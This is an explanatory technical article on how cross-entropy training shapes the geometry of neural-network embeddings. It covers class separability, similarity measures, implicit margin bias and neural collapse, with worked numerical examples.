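# Class separation and same-class similarity in the embeddings of networks trained with cross-entropy loss

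## What does it mean for embeddings to be separated by class?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or one of the ten numerals for a handwritten digit. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer produces a score for every class. The lists in between are the network's internal representations of the input. Researchers usually find that the representations of inputs from the same class are close together and those of inputs from different classes are further apart. The usual training procedure does not require this, since it scores the network only on predicting the right class and never compares two inputs.

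Image search engines rely on this regularity when they return the pictures whose representations are nearest to the query's. Engineers may also rely on it when they cluster a model's representations to see what the model has learned. But "the classes are separated" can mean several things, and a set of representations can fit one meaning perfectly without fitting another.

### The classifier and its loss

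Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe a classifier in two parts. Everything before the last layer is an encoder, a function that takes an input x and returns a vector h(x) of p numbers. This vector is the embedding of x. (Each earlier layer has an embedding of its own, but without further qualification the word means the one just before the last layer.) The last layer is the classifier head. It is linear, with one weight vector w_c and one bias b_c for each of the C classes, and it computes

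z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c.

The score z_c is the logit of class c. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that many of these studies use, p is 2,048.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Cross-entropy, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

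If a network gives three classes the logits 4, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The loss is 0.07 if the correct class has logit 4 and 3.07 if it has logit 1. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the right-hand form of the formula has one term that falls as the correct logit rises and a contractive term that holds all the logits down. Training adjusts the encoder and the head together to reduce the average of this loss over the examples, and each term in that average contains only one embedding.

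Other losses do contain two or more. A contrastive loss takes a pair of examples and penalises distance if they share a class, or closeness if they do not. A triplet loss takes an anchor a, a second example s of the same class and an example d of a different class, and is commonly written

max(0, ‖h(a) − h(s)‖² − ‖h(a) − h(d)‖² + m),

so that it reaches zero once the different-class example is further away than the same-class one by a margin m. The supervised contrastive loss applies the same idea to many pairs at once. These methods have a practical cost, which Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, stress: the number of possible pairs and triplets grows far faster than the number of examples, and training becomes slow and unstable unless someone selects them carefully. Where training uses such a loss, it is no surprise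 that embeddings of one class end up close together. Under cross-entropy the same outcome needs an explanation.

### Separable, clustered, similar

Embeddings are linearly separable if flat boundaries can divide them by class without error. A flat boundary is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. With many classes, embeddings are linearly separable if some linear classifier head gives each example's own class the highest logit.

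Tight clustering is a stronger condition that requires the distance from each embedding to its class mean (the average embedding of its class) to be small relative to the distances between class means.

Same-class similarity means that two embeddings of the same class resemble each other more than two embeddings of different classes do. The usual measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v, cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

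A line can separate two classes perfectly even when embeddings in the same class are neither similar in direction nor close together. For example, class A could have embeddings at (1, 10) and (1, −10), and class B at (−1, 10) and (−1, −10). The vertical axis separates the classes. Yet the cosine between the two class A points is (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions, while the cosine between (1, 10) and its mirror image (−1, 10) in class B is about +0.98. Each point is 2 units from its mirror image and 20 from the other point in its class, so every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class.

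Cross-entropy can still be very small. A head with weights (5, 0) for A and (−5, 0) for B gives each point a logit of 5 for its own class and −5 for the other, so the probability of the correct class is 0.99995 and the loss is about 0.00005. Larger weights would lower the loss further. The second coordinate accounts for nearly all the distance between points of the same class, but it has no effect on the logits.

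Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that their measure of separability does not change under any injective affine map, meaning any combination of stretching, shearing, rotating and shifting that keeps distinct points distinct. Such a map can, however, change distances and angles. Shrinking the second coordinate of the four points a hundredfold, to ±0.1, leaves the classes separated by the same vertical line, but changes the cosine between points in the same class to +0.98 and the cosine between mirror images to −0.98. Separability therefore places almost no constraint on the cosines between embeddings.

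*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) suggests that real networks partly resemble the four-point example. Xu and Liu first prove a general version of the example, for embeddings with more dimensions than there are classes and a training objective that penalises only the size of the head's weights and biases. Under these conditions, one can replace any set of embeddings with another that has the same loss and the same spread of class means, but as much spread within classes as one likes. The proof does not cover objectives that also penalise the size of the embeddings. They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and split the within-class spread into two parts. The part along the directions in which class means differ shrank steadily during training, while the part at right angles to those directions kept growing.

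Wen and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an embedding of two numbers so that they could plot it. Under cross-entropy, the embeddings of the ten digits were separable but still varied a great deal within each class. This variation matters when a system has to compare embeddings without a classification head, such as when deciding whether two photographs show the same person. On a standard test of that task, their face recognition network reached 97.37% accuracy with cross-entropy alone and 99.10% with a contrastive loss added.

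If every embedding lies nearer to its own class mean than to any other, the classes are linearly separable, because the nearest-mean rule picks the class c with the largest value of μ_c · h − ‖μ_c‖²/2, which is linear in the embedding h. Cosine similarity does not always reflect clustering. Points at (1, 0) and (100, 0) have a cosine of 1 but are far apart. Two tight, separate clusters around (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of about 0.9998 between their centers, because both centers lie in almost the same direction from the origin. All three properties hold together in neural collapse, a late-training pattern in which embeddings converge to widely spaced class means.

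### The measures and their blind spots

Probe accuracy is the standard test of linear separability. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the network, take the embeddings h at some layer and train a new linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels from them. The measure is the share of examples that this linear probe classifies correctly:

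accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i 1[predicted class of i = y_i],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The examples should be ones that the probe did not train on. In p dimensions a hyperplane can split p + 1 points in general position in any way whatever, so a probe on 2,048 numbers can fit random labels on 2,000 examples without a mistake. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's result means nothing in that situation, and suggest reducing the number of features first.

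Even a valid probe does not measure the distances between embeddings. Majhi (2026) writes in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* that probes test for a decision boundary, and that two classes can be perfectly separable while their clouds of points interpenetrate at every scale below the margin. Clustering algorithms use a different criterion. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares probes with a method that finds a cluster only where a region of low density separates it from its neighbours, which probes do not require.

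Nearest-neighbour label agreement is the share of examples whose closest other example has the same label:

agreement = (1/n) Σ_i 1[y_nn(i) = y_i],

where nn(i) is the nearest neighbour of example i, by Euclidean distance or by cosine. Variants use the k nearest. It is cheap and often good enough: in Majhi's experiments a nearest-neighbour rate ranked pairs of classes by how confusable they were as well as a much more elaborate topological statistic did. But it registers only local order. A class broken into twenty scattered clumps can score 100%, and the score does not change if the gap between two classes widens from slight to enormous.

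Variance ratios address clustering. Let μ_c be the mean of class c and μ_G the mean of all embeddings, with equally many examples in each class. The within-class and between-class scatter matrices are

Σ_W = average over examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ,

Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ,

and they add up to the total covariance. The simplest summary is Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B), the mean squared distance of examples from their class mean over the mean squared distance of class means from the centre. For the four points Σ_W has the entries 0 and 100 on its diagonal and Σ_B has 1 and 0, so the ratio is 100: very loose clusters. It treats all directions alike, including those that the head does not use.

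Papyan and colleagues use a different ratio, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C, where † marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that exists even for matrices with no ordinary inverse. The ratio compares the spread within classes in each direction with the separation of the class means in that direction, and it ignores directions in which the means do not differ. For the four points it is 0, the value for complete collapse, even though points in the same class lie 20 units apart. Xu and Liu also object that Σ_B has very small eigenvalues, which the pseudo-inverse turns into very large numbers, so the result depends on the cutoff chosen for them. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) prefers a measure built on traces, because a covariance matrix has zero trace only if it is zero. The pseudo-inverse version is still used, for example in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural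 Collapse* (2026), so a report of "collapse" has to name the formula used.

The class separation index of Kornblith and colleagues applies the same thinking to cosines:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total.

Here d_within is the average of 1 − cos over pairs from the same class, and d_total is the average over all pairs. Both averages include each example paired with itself. For classes of equal size, R² is the share of the total variance that lies between classes after every embedding is scaled to length one. For the four points, d_within is 0.990 and d_total is 1, so R² = 0.0099. R² does not measure differences in length, and because it averages over all classes, it can be high even when two classes are thoroughly mixed, if hundreds of others are distinct.

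Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, object to probes on the ground that the accuracy belongs to the layer plus an added classifier, and no longer to the layer alone. Their generalized discrimination value, or GDV, works directly on distances. It shifts each of the D coordinates to mean zero, rescales it to a standard deviation of one half, and then takes

GDV = (1/√D) × (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes).

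The measure is about 0 for shuffled labels and about −1 for well-separated classes. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) reports it alongside linear classification accuracy, because accuracy does not show how far apart two clusters are.

For the four points, the rescaling shrinks the vertical spread to match the horizontal one. The mean distance is then 1 within classes and 1.207 between them, and the GDV is −0.146. Schilling and colleagues obtained almost the same value, −0.14, from two heavily overlapping clouds. The GDV also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees leaves all distances and cosines unchanged but changes the GDV to +0.445.

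The table shows the measures on the original four points and on the version with the second coordinate shrunk a hundredfold.

| Measure | Second coordinate ±10 | Second coordinate ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear boundary | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest-neighbour label agreement | 0% | 100% |
| Cosine between classmates | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B) | 100 | 0.01 |
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | 0 | 0 |
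| R² | 0.0099 | 0.990 |
| GDV | −0.146 | −0.146 |

Three of the seven rows do not change between the two sets, even though nearest-neighbour search would give only wrong answers on the first set and only right ones on the second.

All of these measures stay the same if every embedding doubles in length, and any new measure is worth checking for this property. Majhi first tracked class overlap during training with a statistic that had units of length. Of 12,375 comparisons, 5,633 were significant, but every significant one in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data) was in the wrong direction because the embeddings were spreading out as a whole. With a scale-free version of the statistic, 2,707 comparisons were significant.

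When the sample is small, R² should also be compared with its value under shuffled labels. With C classes of N examples each, the average R² for shuffled labels is (C − 1)/(CN − 1). This is below 0.001 for the full ImageNet training set, but 0.18 for five examples from each of ten classes. For the four points it is one third, so their score of 0.0099 is far below the chance average.

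## Why does cross-entropy draw examples of one class together?

Cross-entropy pulls the embeddings of all examples of a class in the direction of that class's weight vector in the classifier head. This usually brings the examples closer to one another, even though the loss never compares two examples. How much closer they get depends on how much of the embedding the head uses.

### The pull on one embedding

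Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving each quantity a small step along minus its gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For an embedding h with correct class y, the loss is

L = −(w_y · h + b_y) + log Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j).

The first term has the gradient −w_y. The gradient of the logarithm is the average of all the weight vectors, each weighted by its softmax probability. The descent direction is therefore

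−∂L/∂h = w_y − Σ_j p_j w_j = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (w_y − w_k).

This expression includes no other example. In the right-hand form, each wrong class contributes in proportion to the probability the network assigns it, so the force fades as the network becomes confident in the correct class. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) splits the direction into a "pull" along w_y and a "push" away from the other weight vectors, and attributes the tight, separate classes of trained networks to these two forces.

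Take three classes with the weight vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), no biases, and two examples of class 1 with the embeddings (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their cosine is −0.60. The embedding (1, 2) has the logits 1.00, 1.24 and −2.24, and so the probabilities 0.43, 0.55 and 0.02: the head wrongly prefers class 2. The weighted average of the weight vectors is (0.15, 0.46), and the descent direction is

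(1, 0) − (0.15, 0.46) = (0.85, −0.46).

A step of size 1 takes the embedding to (1.85, 1.54). By symmetry, the other embedding moves to (1.85, −1.54). Their cosine rises to 0.18, the distance between them falls from 4 to 3.07, and the loss of each falls from 0.84 to 0.23. A second step raises the cosine to 0.42. This step is only about a third as long because the probability of class 1 has already risen to 0.80.

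The two embeddings moved closer together because each was too far toward a different wrong class, and the loss corrected both errors. Neither embedding's step depended on the other's position.

In real training the head moves too. Yang and colleagues derive the corresponding direction for a weight vector, summed over the training examples:

−∂L/∂w_k = Σ_{examples of class k} (1 − p_k) h − Σ_{other examples} p_k h.

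The two class 1 examples contribute 0.57 × (1, 2) + 0.57 × (1, −2) = (1.13, 0) to the movement of w_1. Their vertical parts cancel, so w_1 grows in the direction of the class mean. Each example pulls its class's weight vector toward itself, and the weight vector then pulls the other examples, so examples of one class can influence each other indirectly.

They also interact through the encoder. An embedding is not free to move by itself, since it changes only when the network's parameters change. Suppose the last layer of the encoder computes h = V a(x), where a(x) is the vector of activations one layer earlier. A gradient step of size η on V for example x then moves the embedding of any other example x′ by

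η (a(x) · a(x′)) (w_y − Σ_j p_j w_j).

When a gradient step on an example x moves its embedding, the embedding of another example x′ with similar activations moves the same way. This helps if x′ belongs to the same class as x and hurts if it doesn't. So the loss determines where each embedding should go, but whether the embeddings can all reach those positions depends on the encoder.

### Directions the head ignores

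If we add a third coordinate to the embeddings, making them (1, 2, 5) and (1, −2, −5), and give all three weight vectors a zero in that place, the logits, probabilities and loss don't change. The descent direction for the first embedding is (0.85, −0.46, 0), so the step leaves its third coordinate at 5. The loss again falls from 0.84 to 0.23, but the cosine between the two embeddings only rises from −0.93 to −0.78. Further steps will not bring them closer than 10 units, because their third coordinates stay at 5 and −5.

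Moving an embedding along a direction doesn't change the softmax output if it adds the same amount to every logit, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. This can happen even when the direction's weights aren't zero. With C classes, the differences depend on at most C − 1 independent directions. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so at least 1,049 independent directions have no effect on the output of a head for 1,000 classes, and at least 2,039 have no effect for ten classes.

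Weight decay can remove the parts of an embedding that don't affect the loss. If training penalised the embedding itself by (λ/2)‖h‖², each step would multiply the third coordinate by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.01, it would fall from 5 to about 0.03 in 500 steps. Yang and colleagues prove a related result for embeddings of limited length. With a fixed head whose weight vectors are equally long and equally spaced, like the one in the example, the loss is lowest when every embedding points exactly along its own class's weight vector, because length in a direction the head ignores does not reduce the loss.

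Ordinary weight decay penalises parameters, not embeddings. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) replaces it with a penalty on the embeddings to make the theory tractable. In the simple layer h = V a(x), this replacement is reasonable because the row of V that produces the third coordinate gets no gradient from the loss, so decay shrinks it by the same factor at every step. The coordinate shrinks too, provided that the activations a(x) do not grow and the head's output still does not depend on that coordinate. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves a similar result for the first layer of a network, where the weights attached to irrelevant parts of the input shrink to zero exponentially under weight decay.

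The optimizer also matters. The gradients of the loss for the different weight vectors always add up to zero, so plain gradient descent can change the sum of the weight vectors only through weight decay. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* uses this sum as a test. In a small ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, stochastic gradient descent with weight decay reduced the squared length of the sum by more than 99.5%. With AdamW, a popular optimizer that rescales each parameter's step separately, the squared length grew to many times its starting value. The rescaling breaks the cancellation between classes. It can also push embeddings along directions that the head ignores, unless those directions line up with the coordinate axes. Theory therefore does not determine how much of this spread remains in practice, and in Xu and Liu's ResNet-50 the spread grew.

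### Maximum margins on fixed embeddings

A well-known theorem about cross-entropy may seem to promise more. If the embeddings are linearly separable, no head attains the lowest possible loss, because multiplying all the weights of a correct head by a larger number always reduces the loss further. The weights grow without limit, and what matters is the direction in which they grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after t steps of gradient descent the weight vector of class k is

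w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + a bounded remainder,

where the vectors ŵ_k minimise Σ_k ‖w_k‖² subject to w_y · h ≥ w_k · h + 1 for every example and every wrong class k. This is the maximum-margin classifier, also known as a support vector machine. It leaves the widest possible gap between its boundaries and the nearest examples. The theorem assumes that the embeddings stay fixed, that the step size is small and that nothing penalises the weights, and it holds for all separable datasets except a negligible set.

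Cross-entropy draws examples of one class together because the loss has an exponential tail. Late in training, an example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−m), where m is the margin between its correct logit and the highest wrong one. As the weights grow, all the margins grow, and the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. The head's weights become a combination of those few examples' embeddings.

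The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the head's direction falls much more slowly, like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the length of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, even though the loss on those images more than doubled.

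None of this makes a class cluster, because the theorem describes training the head on fixed embeddings. On the four points of the previous section, with class A at (1, ±10) and class B at (−1, ±10), gradient descent finds the vertical axis as the boundary and leaves the points where they are. Moving the points to widen the margin wouldn't necessarily cluster them either, since shifting class A to the right widens the gap without bringing its members closer together.

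The same mathematics does say something about similarity if the roles are exchanged. Hold the head fixed, without biases, and train one embedding in very small steps. Its loss is

log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(−(w_y − w_k) · h)),

in which the differences between weight vectors act as the data and h acts as the weights. If any direction puts the correct class ahead of all others, the embedding grows without limit, and its direction tends to that of the shortest h with (w_y − w_k) · h ≥ 1 for every wrong class k. This direction is the same for every example of the class, wherever it started. In the worked example it is (1, 0), so the cosine between the two embeddings tends to 1.

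In theory, the cosine approaches 1 even for the pair with third coordinates 5 and −5, because the first coordinate eventually becomes much larger than the third. But the first coordinate grows only logarithmically, so at a step size of 1 the cosine would take about 35 trillion steps to reach 0.9. The two embeddings would still be 10 units apart at that point.

If the embeddings and the head both train freely, then in the limit of very small steps, training tends toward a stationary point of a different margin problem. This problem minimises the sum of the squared lengths of the weight vectors and the embeddings, subject to the same margins. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reviews the earlier work that proved this, including *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021), which uses no weight decay. The new problem penalises long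 embeddings, and in its best solutions each class shrinks to a point. But a stationary point need not be a best solution, and it may be a saddle. Garrod and colleagues prove that training reaches the collapsed solution, but only for a special starting point and equally large classes whose number is a power of two.

Other optimizers lead to other margins. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, show that on fixed embeddings Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, maximises a margin that limits the largest weight instead of the sum of squared weights. Their proof uses the full dataset at every step and leaves out the small constant that Adam adds for numerical stability. When they included the constant in experiments, the classifier drifted back toward the ordinary margin after a very long time. According to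 *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per step can converge to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier on some datasets. The margin affects where the boundaries go, but the embeddings stay fixed in every version of the theorem.

### Is there a pairwise loss inside cross-entropy?

Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, argue that cross-entropy does much the same job as losses that compare pairs. One of their arguments uses mutual information, which measures how much the embedding reveals about the class. There are two ways to write it:

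I(h; y) = H(y) − H(y|h) = H(h) − H(h|y).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(y|h) is the uncertainty about the class y that remains once the embedding h is known. Cross-entropy equals H(y|h) plus a term that measures how far the head's probabilities are from the true ones. If the head is flexible enough to bring that term to zero, lowering cross-entropy amounts to raising the mutual information, H(y) − H(y|h), because the labels fix H(y). The mutual information also equals H(h) − H(h|y), so a high value appears to require embeddings that are spread out overall, with a large H(h), but compact within each class, with a small H(h|y). Contrastive losses are designed to produce the same kind of embeddings.

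But mutual information determines only the difference between the two entropies, and it does not depend on the distances between points. For the four points, H(h) is log 4 and H(h|y) is log 2, so the mutual information is log 2 whether the second coordinate is ±10 or ±0.1. This is the maximum for two equally common classes. Boudiaf and colleagues introduce distances by comparing each class with a spherical Gaussian centred on its mean, but cross-entropy does not force classes into that shape.

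Their other argument is more concrete. Suppose each weight vector is the sum of its class's embeddings divided by n, the total number of examples. Cross-entropy then becomes

−(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_{j: y_j = y_i} h_i · h_j + (1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k exp((1/n) Σ_{j: y_j = k} h_i · h_j).

The first term now rewards large inner products between examples of the same class, and the second penalises large inner products in general. This is an exact identity, and the substitution is plausible because training moves each weight vector toward the embeddings of its class. Boudiaf and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with this pairwise loss, and both its loss and its accuracy stayed close to those of a network trained with cross-entropy. Inner products also increase when embeddings get longer, so the identity translates into distances only if all embeddings have the same length.

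They also claim that for any head, cross-entropy is an upper bound on a more elaborate pairwise loss, so minimising one approximately minimises the other. The proof has a gap. It adds a penalty (λ/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² to one part of the loss, subtracts it from the other and minimises the two parts separately. The part with the penalty subtracted has no minimum, because adding the same very long vector to every weight vector can make it arbitrarily negative.

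The inequality itself can also fail, for instance when two examples of different classes both have the one-dimensional embedding 1 and the head gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 for each. The cross-entropy is then 1.20, but the pairwise loss it is supposed to exceed is 2.67.

Boudiaf and colleagues also tested cross-entropy on image retrieval, and those results do not depend on the proof. The score was the share of queries whose nearest neighbour had the same label. With cosine similarity, cross-entropy reached 69.2% on a set of bird photographs and 90.6% on a set of clothing photographs. The best earlier methods in their comparison, nearly all of which trained on pairs, had reached 65.9% and 89.7%. Cross-entropy can evidently produce embeddings in which neighbours share a class. The training recipe also included weight decay, label smoothing, dropout and a network pretrained on ImageNet,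 so the results cannot be attributed to the loss function alone.

### From the value of the loss to distances

Das and Chaudhuri (2019), in *On the Separability of Classes with the Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, ask whether the loss value alone shows how well the distances separate the classes. They derive a lower bound on the probability that an example of class c is closer to another example of class c than to an example of a different class. The bound rises as the loss falls.

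The derivation starts with what the head can see. Let A_c be the matrix whose rows are the differences w_j − w_c for every other class j, and let Δh be the difference between two embeddings of class c. Das and Chaudhuri assume that both examples divide their leftover probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions. It follows that

‖A_c Δh‖² = (C − 1) log²(r),

where r is the ratio of the odds that the network gives the correct class for the two examples. Under this assumption, two examples of a class can differ in the head's view only in how confident the network is about them.

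That assumption is strong. The embeddings (1, 2) and (1, −2) have equal odds, so the formula gives 0, but the true value is about 24. One leans toward class 2 and the other toward class 3, which is the kind of difference the assumption rules out.

With two more assumptions, this argument yields a number. The first is that the β-th root of the loss follows an exponential distribution across examples, and β = 4 fitted well on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The second is that the entries of A_c are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero, so multiplying by A_c roughly preserves relative distances. Independence is hard to defend, because every row of A_c contains the same −w_c. Training also aligns the head with the embeddings, so A_c is far from random with respect to them. On CIFAR-10, A_c has 9 rows and the embeddings have 512 numbers, so A_c maps at least 503 independent directions to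 zero.

| Dataset | Test loss | Lower bound | Measured probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.030 | 0.725 | 0.91 to nearly 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.452 | 0.575 | mostly 0.7 to 0.85, lowest 0.546 |

Das and Chaudhuri measured ten pairs of classes on each dataset, in both directions, and describe the results as consistent with the bounds, but the lowest CIFAR-10 value is below its bound. As they predict, separation was generally better at the lower loss, although two networks on two different datasets are weak evidence for this trend.

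The loss value could not guarantee such a bound without assumptions of this kind, because random spread in directions that don't affect the head's output can far exceed every other distance without changing the loss.

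## Which arrangement of embeddings minimises the loss?

Adding a penalty on the size of the embeddings and the head's weights removes the spread within each class that cross-entropy alone leaves. If all classes have the same number of examples, only one arrangement, apart from rotations, then minimises the total loss. In this arrangement, every embedding lies on its class mean, and the class means point in directions as far apart as possible. Papyan and colleagues found that image classifiers move toward this arrangement during training and named the pattern neural collapse.

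### The four properties of neural collapse

Let m_c = μ_c − μ_G be the mean of class c measured from the mean of all embeddings. The definition of neural collapse has four parts, which papers label NC1 to NC4:

- Variability collapse (NC1): the within-class scatter Σ_W shrinks to zero, so each embedding approaches its class mean.
- Simplex arrangement (NC2): the vectors m_c approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
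- Self-duality (NC3): the head's weight vectors w_c approach the vectors m_c, up to a scale factor that all classes share.
- Nearest-mean decisions (NC4): the head comes to pick the class whose mean is nearest to the embedding.

For three classes, a simplex arrangement consists of three arrows of equal length at 120 degrees to each other:

```
  class 2
       \
        \
         o-------- class 1
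        /
       /
  class 3
```

With length one, the arrows are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Four classes point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. As the number of classes grows, the angle shrinks toward 90 degrees:

| Classes | Cosine between any two class means | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.333 | 109.5° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

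No arrangement can push all the pairs further apart. If u_1, …, u_C are vectors of length one, then

0 ≤ ‖u_1 + … + u_C‖² = C + (the sum of the cosines over all C(C − 1) ordered pairs),

so the average cosine is at least −1/(C − 1). It reaches that value only if the vectors add up to zero.

These are cosines between centred means, and the cosines between raw embeddings can be quite different. Many encoders end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no two of their raw embeddings can have a cosine below 0. Three classes might then have their means at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0 between each pair. Subtracting the global mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) changes each cosine to −0.5. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, show that centring any set of equally long vectors at right angles to each other gives a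 simplex arrangement.

### A model in which embeddings move freely

Most proofs about neural collapse use a simplified theory, the unconstrained features model. It leaves out the encoder and treats the embedding of each training example as a free variable that training can place anywhere. The justification is that a large network can fit almost any function on its training examples. In the version that *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* analyses, the quantity to minimise is

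(1/N) Σ_i L_i + (λ_W/2) Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² + (λ_b/2) ‖b‖²,

where L_i is the cross-entropy of example i, N is the number of examples and the three λs set the strength of the penalties. The penalty on the embeddings stands in for weight decay on the encoder.

The loss has no minimum unless the size of the weights and embeddings is limited, as Kothapalli notes in *Neural Collapse* (2022). But if the penalties on size are too strong, every weight and embedding is zero at the minimum. This happens when C√(n λ_W λ_H) is 1 or more, where C is the number of classes, n is the number of examples in each class, and λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on the weights and embeddings. For ten classes of 5,000 examples and both penalties at 0.0005, this number is 0.35, so the minimum is not at zero.

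### Why the minimum is a simplex of points

Convexity explains why each class shrinks to a point. For a fixed head, cross-entropy is a convex function of the embedding, which means that the loss at the average of several embeddings is never higher than the average of their losses. Moving every embedding of a class to the class mean therefore can't raise the loss. It also lowers the penalty, because

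average of ‖h‖² = ‖μ_c‖² + average of ‖h − μ_c‖².

Any spread within a class adds to the penalty and brings no reduction in loss, so the minimum has none.

In the previous section's example, with the three arrows above as weight vectors, moving two class 1 embeddings from (1, 2) and (1, −2) to their mean, (1, 0), lowers the loss from 0.84 to 0.37 and the squared length from 5 to 1. For the embeddings (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5), whose third coordinate doesn't affect the head's output, moving both to their mean lowers the squared length from 26 to 1 but leaves the loss at 0.37, so only the penalty is reduced.

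This leaves one embedding h_c per class. *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Lu and Steinerberger, 2020) gives a short proof of the rest for unit-length embeddings and weight vectors, without biases. Much the same reasoning works if the lengths are penalised instead of fixed.

Call (w_c − w_k) · h_c the margin of class c over class k. The loss of class c is

log(1 + Σ_{k≠c} exp(−margin of c over k)).

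Cross-entropy loss is convex in the margins and treats all the wrong classes alike, so for a given average margin, the total loss is lowest when all C(C − 1) margins are equal.

The next question is how large the average margin can be. If w̄ and h̄ are the averages of the weight vectors and of the embeddings over the classes, then

average margin = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_c (w_c − w̄) · (h_c − h̄).

For fixed total squared lengths, the sum is largest when w̄ and h̄ are zero and each w_c is the same positive multiple s of h_c. Each weight vector in the head then points in the same direction as the corresponding embedding, a property called self-duality.

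The margin of c over k is now s(‖h_c‖² − h_c · h_k), and the margin of k over c is s(‖h_k‖² − h_c · h_k). The two margins can be equal only if h_c and h_k have the same length. With equal lengths and equal margins, every pair of classes has the same cosine, which must be −1/(C − 1) because the embeddings add up to zero. Such an arrangement exists in any space with at least C − 1 dimensions, so the embeddings that minimise the loss form a simplex.

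If three embeddings of length one sit at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, and the head uses the same three vectors as its weights, the average loss is 0.456. If the vectors are 120 degrees apart instead, the loss falls to 0.369. Longer weight vectors would reduce both losses, but Lu and Steinerberger show that the best arrangement is the same whatever the limit on weight length.

### Can training get stuck somewhere else?

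Training may not find this minimum. The total loss is not convex in the weights and embeddings together, because the logits are products of the two. A non-convex function can have local minima, points from which every small step leads uphill even though a lower point exists elsewhere.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* proves that this one has no such traps. For equally large classes and at least as many dimensions as classes, every global minimum has equal biases, weight vectors in a simplex arrangement and embeddings

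h_i = √(λ_W / (λ_H n)) w_y,

where y is the class of example i. If there are more dimensions than classes, every other point where the gradient vanishes is a strict saddle, meaning that the total curves downward in at least one direction. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) extends this result to equal numbers of dimensions and classes.

For example, the gradient is zero when all weights and embeddings are zero, because the gradient for the weights is proportional to the embeddings and vice versa. But if the penalties are weak enough, moving both slightly towards a simplex arrangement lowers the total loss.

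The proof rewrites the problem in terms of the logits. The smallest penalty on weights and embeddings that produce a particular table of logits is a convex function of that table, so the rewritten problem is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. Splitting the logits back into weights and embeddings creates saddles, but the loss can be lowered from them by moving the weights and embeddings along a spare dimension at right angles to all the weight vectors. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles like these, so in this model it ends in neural collapse.

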